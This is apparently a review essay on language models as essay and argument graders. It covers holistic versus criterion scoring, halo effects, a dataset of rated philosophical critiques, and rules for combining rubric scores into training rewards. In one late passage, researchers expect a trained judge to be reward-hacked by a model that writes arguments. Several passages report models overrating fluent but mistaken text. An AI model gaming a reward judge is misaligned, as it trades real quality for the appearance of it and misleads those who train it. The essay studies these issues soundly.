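Removing the average difference between model and human scores shrinks the gap between overall and criterion scores on ELLIPSE from about .2 to about .1. On DREsS, after the same adjustment, the model agrees with the human graders better on language than on content or organization. For anyone grading arguments, the weaker agreement on content is a bigger concern than constant harshness, because wrong rankings are harder to correct.

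Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting the harshness by having people grade a small sample of essays and adjusting the model's scores by the average difference. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect a bias. A testing program would need more than five to estimate its size precisely and would have to repeat this for each criterion.

The study cannot show that the scoring format caused the difference in agreement, because the overall scores and the criterion scores come from different essays by different writers. Human scores were also more spread out on ASAP 2.0 (a standard deviation of 1.01) than on ELLIPSE (.58 to .69), and agreement is harder to achieve when essays differ less. It is also unclear which analytic set-up the researchers used, because they say the scores were generated independently for each criterion, but their sample prompt lists the criteria together.

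The full rubric raised agreement on the overall score from .53 to .60 but lowered agreement on the criteria, from .32 to .24 on ELLIPSE and from .41 to .39 on DREsS. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions in one prompt interfere with one another.

### The same argumentative essays, scored both ways

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organization RAND, held the essays constant. They compared five ways of using a model as a grader:

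- a *single rubric*, with one request and one overall score;
- *metaprompting*, in which a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail;
- a *list of items*, with a separate yes/no request for each item;
- *criteria decomposition*, in which a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria;
- *prompt optimization*, in which software searches for the wording that produces the smallest errors on practice examples.

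The report tested the methods on four sets of expert-graded material: argumentative essays, biology answers, records of models attempting to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The single rubric was the most accurate method overall. The headline error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points comes from the DNA and harmful-request sets and compares the single rubric with weaker baseline models.

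The 235 essays came from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative writing by American students in grades 6 to 12. Experts had given each essay an overall score from 1 to 6. The table shows the normalized average distance between the model's score and the experts', so lower is better. If the researchers normalized by the scale's five-point range, an error of .13 is about two-thirds of a point.

| Model | Single rubric | Decomposed criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
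|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .134 | .136 | .131 | .202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .128 | .142 | .128 | .319 |
| GPT-4o | .119 | .155 | .125 | .333 |
| GPT-4o mini | .129 | .167 | .152 | .300 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .136 | .180 | .137 | .137 |

Decomposition did worse than a single rubric with every model. The gap was negligible for GPT-4.1 and small for GPT-4.1 mini, but for the other three models it was large enough that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Three administrative assistants with no special training in writing each scored 47 essays, with an average error of .159. Every model with a single rubric came closer to the experts, although three people are a very small comparison group.

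The test favors the single rubric in one respect, because the experts used the same rubric to give their overall scores. A model that scores essays with that rubric should match the experts more easily than one that scores six narrower criteria and combines the results. The criterion scores could describe the essays well and still add up to a different score from the experts' holistic one.

The quality of the criteria may matter too. A model wrote them, and Dev and colleagues set the weights using 85 practice examples that models had also written. They suspect that the method fitted these examples too closely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved graders' accuracy by 27% on average. The RAND result is therefore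 stronger evidence against automatic decomposition than against criteria that experienced teachers have written and tested.

Dev and colleagues did not test the list of items on the essays. On the biology answers, each with its own checklist of up to 22 points, separate requests reduced the error of the three smaller models (for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from .263 to .155) and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once while larger ones can manage them, which seems plausible. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current graders may benefit even less from separate requests.

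### When the list leaves out completeness

Chen and colleagues also report a finding by Zhang (2026) that a holistic judge with a detailed rubric did better than item-by-item judges where completeness mattered. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), which seems to be the paper in question, describes a careful comparison. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer in the same layout. The designs differed in what the judge had to do:

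- The *holistic* judge evaluated the whole candidate against a rubric that included correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to break the answer into parts.
- The *candidate-side* judge split the candidate into single claims and checked each against the reference.
- The *reference-side* judge split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one.
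- The *bidirectional* judge did both.

Suppose the reference answer gives three reasons for compulsory voting and a student correctly gives only one of them. The candidate-side judge finds one claim, which the reference supports, so the answer looks perfect. Unlike that judge's main prompt, the holistic judge's rubric mentioned completeness, which gave grounds for a lower score.

If the holistic judge's advantage was mainly over the candidate-side judge, the instructions could explain it as well as the format. A reference-side judge works item by item, yet it would also notice the two missing reasons. A grader that checks only the claims an essay makes will overlook an objection the writer never considered, which resembles Sadler's complaint about preset criteria. Reference-side judging is difficult for essays, though, because a good argument seldom has a reference answer that lists everything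 it should contain.

### Criterion scores for arguments

Many teachers want criterion scores for feedback, whether or not those scores predict the overall score. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models can produce criterion scores for argumentative writing. They used 1,783 essays by American eighth-graders about how computers affect people. Human graders had scored each essay on ideas and content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency, and conventions. The researchers merged the six score levels into three (weak, fair and strong), partly because language models are less reliable when score levels are narrow.

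Each of their prompts covered one criterion. It gave the writers' age (13), defined the criterion, described each level and included one example essay per level. The model had to justify its score, give the score, and then state how confident it was. With more than one example per level, the smaller models often returned badly formatted answers and scored much less accurately.

Favero and colleagues compared the language models with BigBird, an older kind of model that can take in long texts but does not write them. They trained BigBird on human scores of weak, fair or strong for each criterion. It estimated the probability that an essay was better than weak and the probability that it was better than fair, so training penalized confusing weak with strong more than confusing weak with fair. BigBird agreed with the human graders better than the language models did on all five criteria. Small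 open-weight language models were still competitive without training on the human scores, especially on the criteria that depend most on reasoning.

That is more encouraging than the DREsS results, where content was the weakest criterion. But the two studies used different prompts and scales, and agreement is easier with three levels than with nine half-point steps. None of the five criteria measures whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. "Ideas and content" comes closest, but it covers how fully and clearly a writer develops and supports ideas, so the tidy essay with the missing step could score well on it. Favero and colleagues also didn't collect overall scores from the same models, so their study cannot show which format is more accurate.

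### One request or a separate request for each criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the second and third set-ups by giving three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) the same texts and criteria, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request. The texts were nine samples from public collections with human scores, including 258 essays from ELLIPSE. The other samples contained chemistry answers, chatbot replies and short dialogues.

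The format made little difference overall. Only four of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine samples) showed a clear difference, and two of those were Luna's and Gemini's gains on the essays.

| Model | Exact matches with human scores on ELLIPSE, separate requests | Change with one request | Average distance from human scores, separate requests | Average distance, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
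| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | +5.9 points | −1.28 | −1.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | +6.1 points | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% | −1.5 points | −1.16 | −1.22 |

On the other eight samples combined, using one request changed accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

The accuracy figures are far below the 51.4% that one human grader achieved against the average of the others. This is partly because nearly half the human scores fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. But rounding moves the human average by only about a quarter of a point, so it does not explain why three current models graded learners' essays so harshly. Human graders put 36% of the scores at the top two levels, while none of the three models put more than about 4% there. Kucia and colleagues found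 the same harshness in older models, so it has evidently persisted. They suggest that models without information about the writer may default to a native speaker's standard.

There are two possible explanations for Luna's improvement on the essays. One is that a model given all six criteria together can tell what each is supposed to cover. If it gets a separate request about phraseology, it may count grammar mistakes against the writer there and again under grammar, syntax and conventions. Luna's accuracy did rise on syntax (from 13% to 31%), vocabulary (12% to 26%) and phraseology (8% to 19%). The other explanation is that the six scores influenced one another and moved closer together. On cohesion, where Luna had been most accurate, its accuracy fell from 45% to 33%. A halo effect could produce this pattern if it raised scores that were too low and lowered one that was about right, but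 the published figures are not enough to decide between the explanations.

Some of the difference between formats arises because the models are inconsistent even on identical requests. Luna changed 24% of its verdicts when the format changed and 14% when it received the same request twice. Gemini changed 12% and 7%.

Asking about the criteria in separate requests took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Much of the cost comes from the models' writing about each criterion, which they do in either format.

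Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, which takes all the criteria in one request and returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of text. In one version, it matched the human scores on ELLIPSE 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human grader did. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of classification tasks, and Rao and Callison-Burch cannot rule out that the training data included some of the test material. If the result holds up, the choice of model matters far more than the format, since switching formats never gained more than about six points on these essays.

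### Do language models show halo effects?

Language models probably do show halo effects, though the studies above measured accuracy, not halo. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate requests their main method because of the evidence on human graders and related effects in models, citing Stureborg and colleagues (2024), Hu and colleagues (2024) and Feuer and colleagues (2025). Chen and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025) on "criteria entanglement", in which a model's judgment on one criterion interferes with its judgment on another. Chen and colleagues add that every extra criterion creates new chances for interference, and that a list of criteria also lets the grader ignore everything not on it.

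Scoring each criterion in a separate request prevents one score from influencing another. For example, the model's input when it scores the reply to the objection doesn't include its score for clarity. Separate requests also remove any effect of the order of the criteria, whereas randomizing the order for human graders only reduces it.

A separate request does not stop the model from forming the same impression again. Each time, it processes the whole essay, including the confident opening and the tidy sentences, before it judges the reply to the objection. If fluent prose raises its scores, it will raise them in all four requests. In the Pearson experiment, a different person scored each criterion, whereas four requests to one model are more like asking the same grader four times after erasing her memory of the earlier scores.

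The formula for the correlation between reasoning and organization scores can show how little it might help to ask for them separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each score's variance consists of 4 for the quality itself, 3 for the model's general impression of the essay, 1 for influence between the scores in one answer, and 2 for random error. Suppose also that the two qualities correlate at .50 in the essays, which adds 2 to the covariance.

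| How the two criteria are scored | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|
| One request | (2 + 3 + 1) / 10 = .60 |
| Two requests to the same model | (2 + 3) / 9 = .56 |
| Two graders with unrelated impressions | 2 / 9 = .22 |

Separate requests would help much more if most of the halo came from one score influencing the next. The correlation from a single request is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

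Using a different model for each criterion would come closer to the Pearson design, but it would work only if the models' impressions were unrelated. Rao and Callison-Burch found that models agreed with one another more than with the human scores on all seven samples with graded scales. On ELLIPSE, the average kappa was .38 between models and .18 between models and people (these averages include Jev, another grader, which returns only probabilities). The median score of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single model's score. Part of what the models share is strictness, which is not halo because it is not an impression of a particular essay. Still, graders that make the same mistakes cannot correct one another, so adding a second model may not bring the same advantage as adding a second human grader.

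Accuracy against human scores is also a poor test for halo, because the human scores may contain it. In HelpSteer2, one of the collections that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human ratings of the correctness of an AI assistant's replies correlated at .94 with ratings of their overall helpfulness. A model that let its overall impression influence every criterion might match such ratings better than one that judged each criterion on its merits. If the people who scored the ELLIPSE essays let their impression of one criterion affect their scores on others, the gain from scoring everything in one request could come partly from the model reproducing that halo.

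Language models allow an experiment that is harder to run with people. A researcher can change only one quality of an essay and request a score for a criterion that the change should not affect. For example, she could add ten spelling mistakes to the compulsory-voting essay and ask, in a fresh request, only about the reply to the objection. The reply is as faulty as before, so a lower average score over many requests and many essays would be illusory halo. She could also repair the reply and check whether the score for wording goes up. Running the same test with all the criteria in one request would show how much of the halo passes from one score to another and how much comes from the model's impression of the essay in each request.

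## Can the quality of a philosophical argument be divided into parts?

Philosophers can name the parts of a good argument, and a small group of them can learn to score those parts fairly consistently. But the value of one part often depends on another, so adding up separate scores can give a worthless argument a respectable total. The best evidence comes from about 1,500 objections to philosophical and political claims, which researchers rated overall and on six criteria. These were single objections, though, and a philosophy essay contains much more.

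### How philosophers grade

Philosophy departments differ over whether to attach numbers to their criteria. The University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* cover five areas: thesis, organization, use of sources, argument, and grammar and spelling. Each area has five levels, from "fails completely" to "exemplary", and each criterion carries points. A paper that mentions counterarguments without rebutting them is rated "needs improvement" for argument. The department hopes shared criteria will make grades more consistent between instructors.

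The five areas overlap somewhat. For example, exemplary organization has to suit the thesis, so a student with a muddled thesis may lose points twice. Adding up the points can also hide a failed argument, as in the tidy essay with a missing step.

The University of Washington's *Qualifying Paper Rubric*, for a paper graduate students must pass, has nearly the same five headings, but the faculty write comments under each one and give no scores. Among other things, the paper must make a clear philosophical "move" by the standards of its sub-field. Judging that requires knowing the field and reading the whole paper. The faculty also discuss how independently the student worked, which the paper does not show.

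Harrell's *Paper Grading Rubric*, from Carnegie Mellon University, divides the argument itself, with separate rows for the thesis and the premises. In an excellent paper, the reader can see each reason for the thesis, which premises the writer takes as given, and which the writer argues for. This standard rewards a structure that is easy to follow, whether or not the argument works.

Individual teachers disagree too. *Sharing paper assignment rubrics* (2011), a post on the philosophy teaching blog In Socrates Wake, includes a letter from a professor who found rubrics very useful for both teaching and grading but revised them every semester. *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments* is by a philosophy teacher who also uses rubrics extensively, but mainly to tell students in advance what to aim for, and who has resisted adding up points to get a grade. Both seem to think criteria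 help students, but they differ over whether the criteria should produce the grade, which is close to Sadler's worry about preset lists.

A small experiment shows that philosophers' scores on their own criteria can conflict with their general opinions. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy students and scholars, who together wrote a rubric with six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigor, depth and originality. Each year they scored anonymous answers to philosophical questions, some by philosophers with doctorates and some by a language model. In 2025 the model was GPT-4.5, and its answers scored higher than the human ones on all six criteria, by 0.2 points out of 5 for originality and 0.7 for coherence. Yet in interviews the same participants said that AI lacked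 originality and deep understanding.

Meng and colleagues suspect that the rubric misses something the participants value. The participants may also have judged better when they did not know who had written what, or the model's fluent prose may have raised every score through a halo effect. The study cannot settle this because the group was small and shrank over the three years, and there are no figures for how well its members agreed.

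### Judging objections instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well language models reason about what they call conceptual questions. These are questions, such as whether people have free will, that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which arguments can still make progress. Since nobody can check a model's conclusion on such a question, the researchers collected and rated arguments instead.

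They give three reasons for doing this: arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, they are easier still to evaluate in context, and judging an argument on one criterion is sometimes easier than judging it as a whole.

Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob objects that our moral intuitions about certain cases, such as the trolley problem, do not depend only on consequences. He also objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central, and that the second is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. They can also agree that the second becomes almost irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.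 How much each objection matters therefore depends on what Alice said.

Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't give a theoretical justification for these claims, but they offer some evidence. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. In the researchers' own ratings, people with opposite views about whether an objection's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the objection was, though this was only one case.

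The approach works less well when a position rests on a disputed view, such as the existence of God, and the objection only denies that view, because the rater then has to take a side on it. The third claim has the weakest support, because the researchers did not compare judging by criterion with judging the argument as a whole. Their rubric also has a problem with judging two of the most important criteria separately.

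### Six criteria and an overall rating

Each item in the dataset consists of a position, which may be a single argument or a longer text, and a critique that tries to refute it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? |
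| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? (0 is best) |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality and strength are meant as proportions, and multiplying them gives the extent to which a critique refutes the position. A critique with a centrality of .5 and a strength of 1 completely refutes something that accounts for half of the position's support, so the extent is 50%.

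The overall rating depends on the others. Raters start from strength times centrality, then use their judgment to adjust for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. According to the rubric, insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from .5 to .6, while a perfect refutation in unclear, rambling and mistaken prose might get only .5. Any close match between the overall rating and the product of strength and centrality is therefore partly a result of these instructions, and is not evidence that quality naturally divides this way.

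A critic of the short essay on compulsory voting might point out that taxes and jury duty do limit people's freedom. The objection is sound, so its strength is near 1. But it doesn't affect the student's main reason, that politicians neglect people who don't vote, and the student could instead say that the restriction is justified. The objection's centrality might therefore be about .3, and its overall rating would be about the same.

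### Two objections to one argument

Many philosophers hold that no statement about what ought to be the case follows from statements about what is the case. In one item in the dataset, the position is that an argument about a character called Aunt Dahlia refutes this view. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain descriptions, but the conclusion is a moral claim.

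The first critique says that the argument fails because the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. The other critique says that the trouble lies in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whatever she thinks we ought to do, we ought to do, and that is a moral claim. Three raters scored both:

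| Scale | "The first premise contains an ought" | "The second premise is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, .10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | .20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | .90, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Overall** | 0, 0, .05 | .95, 1, 1 |

The two critiques are about equally clear, focused and relevant, and differ only in strength and correctness. With dead weight reversed so that 1 is best, the first critique's six criterion scores would average about .67. Its overall rating is rightly about 0, because an objection that is mistaken about its only point does not weaken the argument it targets, however clear it is.

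Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, accepted the mistaken critique and scored it 1.0 for correctness, .9 for strength and .9 overall. This one misreading made all three scores wrong, much as one disagreement about whether a pupil had understood the task affected the scores on five criteria in the German study.

### When one part sets the value of another

The product of strength and centrality captures a kind of dependence that an average hides. With invented scores, three very different critiques have nearly the same average:

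| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive objection to a side issue | .1 | 1 | .55 | .10 |
| Objection to the main claim that rests on a falsehood | 1 | 0 | .50 | 0 |
| Fairly good objection to a fairly important claim | .5 | .5 | .50 | .25 |

Only the third weakens the position much. A high score for strength matters only in proportion to centrality, and vice versa.

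Correctness affects strength less consistently. A critique with no true statements always has a strength of 0. But if a critique makes one sound argument and then adds a false example, its correctness falls while its strength usually stays the same, because the sound argument doesn't depend on the example. A critique can also be entirely correct but worthless, for example if it makes only a trivial point. The effect of a false statement depends on whether the argument relies on it, which a score for the proportion of true statements does not measure.

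Clarity works more like a condition for the other scores, since ratings of strength and centrality mean little if the rater can't understand the critique. When Cooper and colleagues compare a model's ratings with a person's, they therefore use only clarity and the overall rating if the person scored clarity below .5. Dead weight leads only to a small adjustment. The "single issue" scale does not measure quality, since a critique with two good objections may be better than a critique with one.

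Because strength and centrality depend on each other, raters can also disagree about both and still agree about the critique as a whole. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a very important test, but the test is in fact unimportant. One rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting passes every important test, which makes the critique central but weak. Another might take the target to be the narrower claim that approval voting passes this particular test, which makes the critique strong but not central. Both raters will rightly conclude that it does little damage.

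If one grader scored only centrality and another only strength, however, the first might give a 1 on the first reading and the second a 1 on the second reading. The product would be 1, a perfect refutation, for an objection that both graders think is poor. The four ratings of a real critique of approval voting show a milder version of the problem:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
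|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | .50 | .67 | .34 | .35 |
| Finnveden | .34 | .94 | .32 | .35 |
| Nguyen | .50 | .55 | .28 | .27 |
| Oesterheld | .33 | .63 | .21 | .29 |

The strength scores range from .55 to .94, but the overall ratings are within .08 of one another. Multiplying Cooper's centrality score by Finnveden's strength score would give .47, well above any of the four actual products.

The usual remedy for the halo effect is to give each criterion to a different grader, or to send a model a separate request for each. Here that would introduce a new error, because the two scores only make sense together. A program could avoid this by asking for the product of the two scores as a single criterion ("how far does this refute the position?") or by fixing the target of the critique before anyone scores it. Cooper and colleagues do something like the first when they measure agreement, but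 they keep the two separate scales because raters found them helpful for thinking about a critique and understanding one another's ratings.

### How far the raters agree

The 2025 release contained 951 critiques of 442 positions, about half of them written by language models. Six people gave 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and the others rated between 25 and 211 each. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

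The researchers report agreement as one combined figure, the average distance between two people's ratings on a 0-to-1 scale. The overall rating counts for half of this figure, the product of strength and centrality for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. The average distance between Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld was .139 on the 209 critiques they both rated. The other two main raters were .151 and .159 from Cooper. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was .20 to .21 from her on the same critiques.

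Cooper and colleagues do not give agreement for each criterion, but they print every rater's scores for a few critiques. The table shows the largest gap between any two raters on five of these:

| Scale | Aunt Dahlia, first critique | Aunt Dahlia, second critique | Approval voting | Poverty and freedom | Housing quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0 | 0 | .17 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength | .10 | 0 | .39 | .53 | .50 |
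| Correctness | .20 | 0 | .04 | .61 | .12 |
| Clarity | 0 | .10 | .06 | .14 | .03 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | .05 | .05 | .08 | .43 | .57 |

Five critiques are too few for an estimate, and the researchers chose the last two as examples of disagreement. Still, the pattern is plausible. The raters agreed easily on dead weight and focus, had little trouble with clarity, and disagreed seriously only about strength. The combined figure includes the easier criteria, so it probably overstates agreement on strength.

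The poverty critique attacks the view that only interference by other people can make someone less free, so lack of money never does. It compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this a strength of .30, and the others gave it .70 to .83. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, which no rubric could have settled.

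In the other dispute, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving people. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Strength scores ran from .20 to .70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone holding the position would already have taken this into account.

The researchers also tested how much discussion helps. Four to six people rated 52 critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only if an argument persuaded them. Their ratings were on average .08 to .13 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and .06 to .07 away afterwards. Most of the large disagreements came from different interpretations of the position or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation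 needs, and only three remained large after the discussion.

The raters agreed well by the standards of philosophy, but they were a few people with similar interests, most of whom had worked on the rubric together. A different group might agree with each other just as closely but give different scores. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more over the large philosophical questions.

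Current model scores on the dataset don't use the separate criteria. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Epoch AI estimates that even an ideal rater would reach only about .85. In August 2026 the best models were well below that. Other researchers use the combined distance instead, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does for 747 of the human-written critiques.

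### Training a judge on the overall rating

A follow-up project, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, asked whether a model could learn to rate critiques from these examples. The researchers used only the overall rating. They prompted the model to consider how far the critique refutes the argument, and then its insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material, but to answer with one digit from 0 to 9. In Haswell and Elliot's terms, this is trait-informed holistic scoring.

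The model was Qwen 3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers calculated its rating as the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one, without having it write out its reasoning. They then trained it to concentrate its probabilities around the expert's rating, penalizing small errors less than large ones. They repeated this with five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

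Ranking error penalizes a model for putting two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. The penalty is the gap between the expert's ratings of the two critiques. In the 2025 release, GPT-5 had an average error of .080, compared with .173 for random ratings.

Training reduced the error on all five test sets and closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one of the five divisions, the error fell from .111 to .076 with standard training and to .053 with four times as many passes through the data, although the longer run used only 262 critiques.

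Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Before training, the model gave an average score of .72 to the 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated .1 or lower, and it scored 29% of them at .9 or higher. It scored 10% of the 42 bad critiques written by people that high. After training, it scored none of the bad critiques that high.

The researchers suggest that the untrained model may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for quality. The dataset could also have exaggerated the problem, because they used other models to select critiques that models tend to overrate. Training might then have taught the model only to distrust a certain style. To check, they had the critiques rewritten, and the trained model kept its advantage. It also did better on Chinese translations in three of the five divisions, but worse in the other two.

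These tests make it unlikely that the model memorized wording, but other cues can remain after paraphrasing. For example, Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could do well by favoring long critiques. The researchers who trained the judge also expect reward hacking to be a major problem if anyone uses it to train a model that writes arguments.

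The experiment shows that a model can learn an overall judgment of philosophical objections from a few hundred examples. It does not show whether the separate criteria would help, because nobody trained a judge on them. The data could be used to train one judge on the overall rating and another on the product of strength and centrality, along with correctness and clarity, and both could then rank the same new critiques.

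### From single objections to whole essays

The dataset's criteria measure how much a critique weakens someone else's position. A philosophy essay usually has to defend its own position, often with several arguments that support one another, and raters would have to decide what each part of the essay is central to. A critique may make one good point and ignore the rest, but an essay that ignores the most obvious objection to its thesis has a serious fault.

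The rubric also gives little credit for anything besides refutation. Insight can raise a middling critique's score only slightly, so an essay whose main achievement is a new distinction or a better question would score poorly. The clear philosophical "move" that Washington's faculty look for might be that kind of achievement.

Some of the scheme could still apply to parts of essays. When the student defending compulsory voting replies to the objection about freedom, the reply is a critique of that objection. Its centrality is high because it attacks the claim on which the objection rests, but its strength is close to 0. How much the weak reply hurts the essay depends on how serious the objection was. Deciding that would require another rating and another judgment about the essay as a whole.

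## How should separate scores be combined into one reward?

Suppose a grader scores two philosophy essays from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy of exposition, organization and strength of the main argument. Essay A gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, and essay B gets 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both total 16, so a model trained on the total would learn that they are equally good, although essay A's argument fails. Other rules put B ahead, but each has faults, and the best choice depends on how the criteria are related. The usual rule in training is a weighted sum, which did serious harm in a medical experiment but worked well for general writing. In the two studies that compared the methods, giving a judge all the criteria and asking for one score worked better than adding up separate verdicts.

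### Five rules applied to four essays

Two more invented essays show the faults. Essay C gets 3 for everything. Essay D gets 4, 4, 1 and 5 because it makes a strong argument in a chaotic order.

| Rule | A (5, 5, 5, 1) | B (3, 4, 4, 5) | C (3, 3, 3, 3) | D (4, 4, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Sum with the argument counted double | 17 | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
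| Product | 125 | 240 | 81 | 80 |
| Sum, but 0 if the argument gets less than 3 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 14 |

Sums are *compensatory*, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Giving the argument more weight reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Counting the argument double puts B ahead of A, but A still beats C, whose argument is passable. Counting it triple brings A and C level. To put A behind an essay with 2 for everything, the argument would have to count more than nine times as much as each other criterion, and the other three would then make up less than a quarter of the total weight.

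Using the lowest score as the reward penalizes A properly, but it penalizes D just as harshly for its organization. It also ranks B no higher than C. Since B's lowest score is for clarity, B would get the same reward if its argument were much weaker.

The product ranks B first but A above C, because multiplying by A's score of 1 doesn't lower its product. If the same scores ran from 0 to 4, A's product would be 0 and B's would be 72, so the ranking depends on where the scale starts. Multiplying strength by centrality made sense for critiques because both are proportions with a real zero, but organization scores are not.

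The last row requires a pass on the argument and produces the order B, D, C, A, which many philosophy teachers would probably accept. It is a *gated* rule, in which one criterion decides whether the rest of the sum counts. Small grading errors can therefore have a large effect. An essay with 3 for argument and 5 on each of the other three criteria gets 18, but it gets nothing if the grader lowers the argument score by a point. This is a problem because the raters of philosophical critiques disagreed most about strength. Once an essay passes, the rule is compensatory again, so the essay with 18 beats B.

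A *conjunctive* rule gives credit only if an essay meets every required criterion. With a pass mark of 3 on every criterion, B and C would get full credit and A and D would get none.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the algorithm reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. This happens when all eight essays in a group fail the gate and get 0, even if one came much closer to passing than the rest.

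### The weighted sum and the single judgment

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as the general form of a reward based on a rubric. The usual version also divides by the total weight, so that prompts with longer lists don't earn larger rewards:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list of criteria, each labeled by importance, and rates the response from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation is analytic scoring, and implicit aggregation is what Haswell and Elliot call trait-informed holistic scoring.

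One medical prompt from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones, using the right formula and recommending a safe dose of about 150 mEq, have a weight of 1.0 each. The three important criteria have a weight of 0.7 each, the optional one 0.3, and the one about a pitfall to avoid 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria would therefore get 4.3/5.3, or .81.

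Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, using rubrics that other models had written from reference answers. Training with either form of aggregation improved the model. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, and the researchers concluded that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". They still see a case for explicit aggregation because developers can inspect it criterion by criterion.

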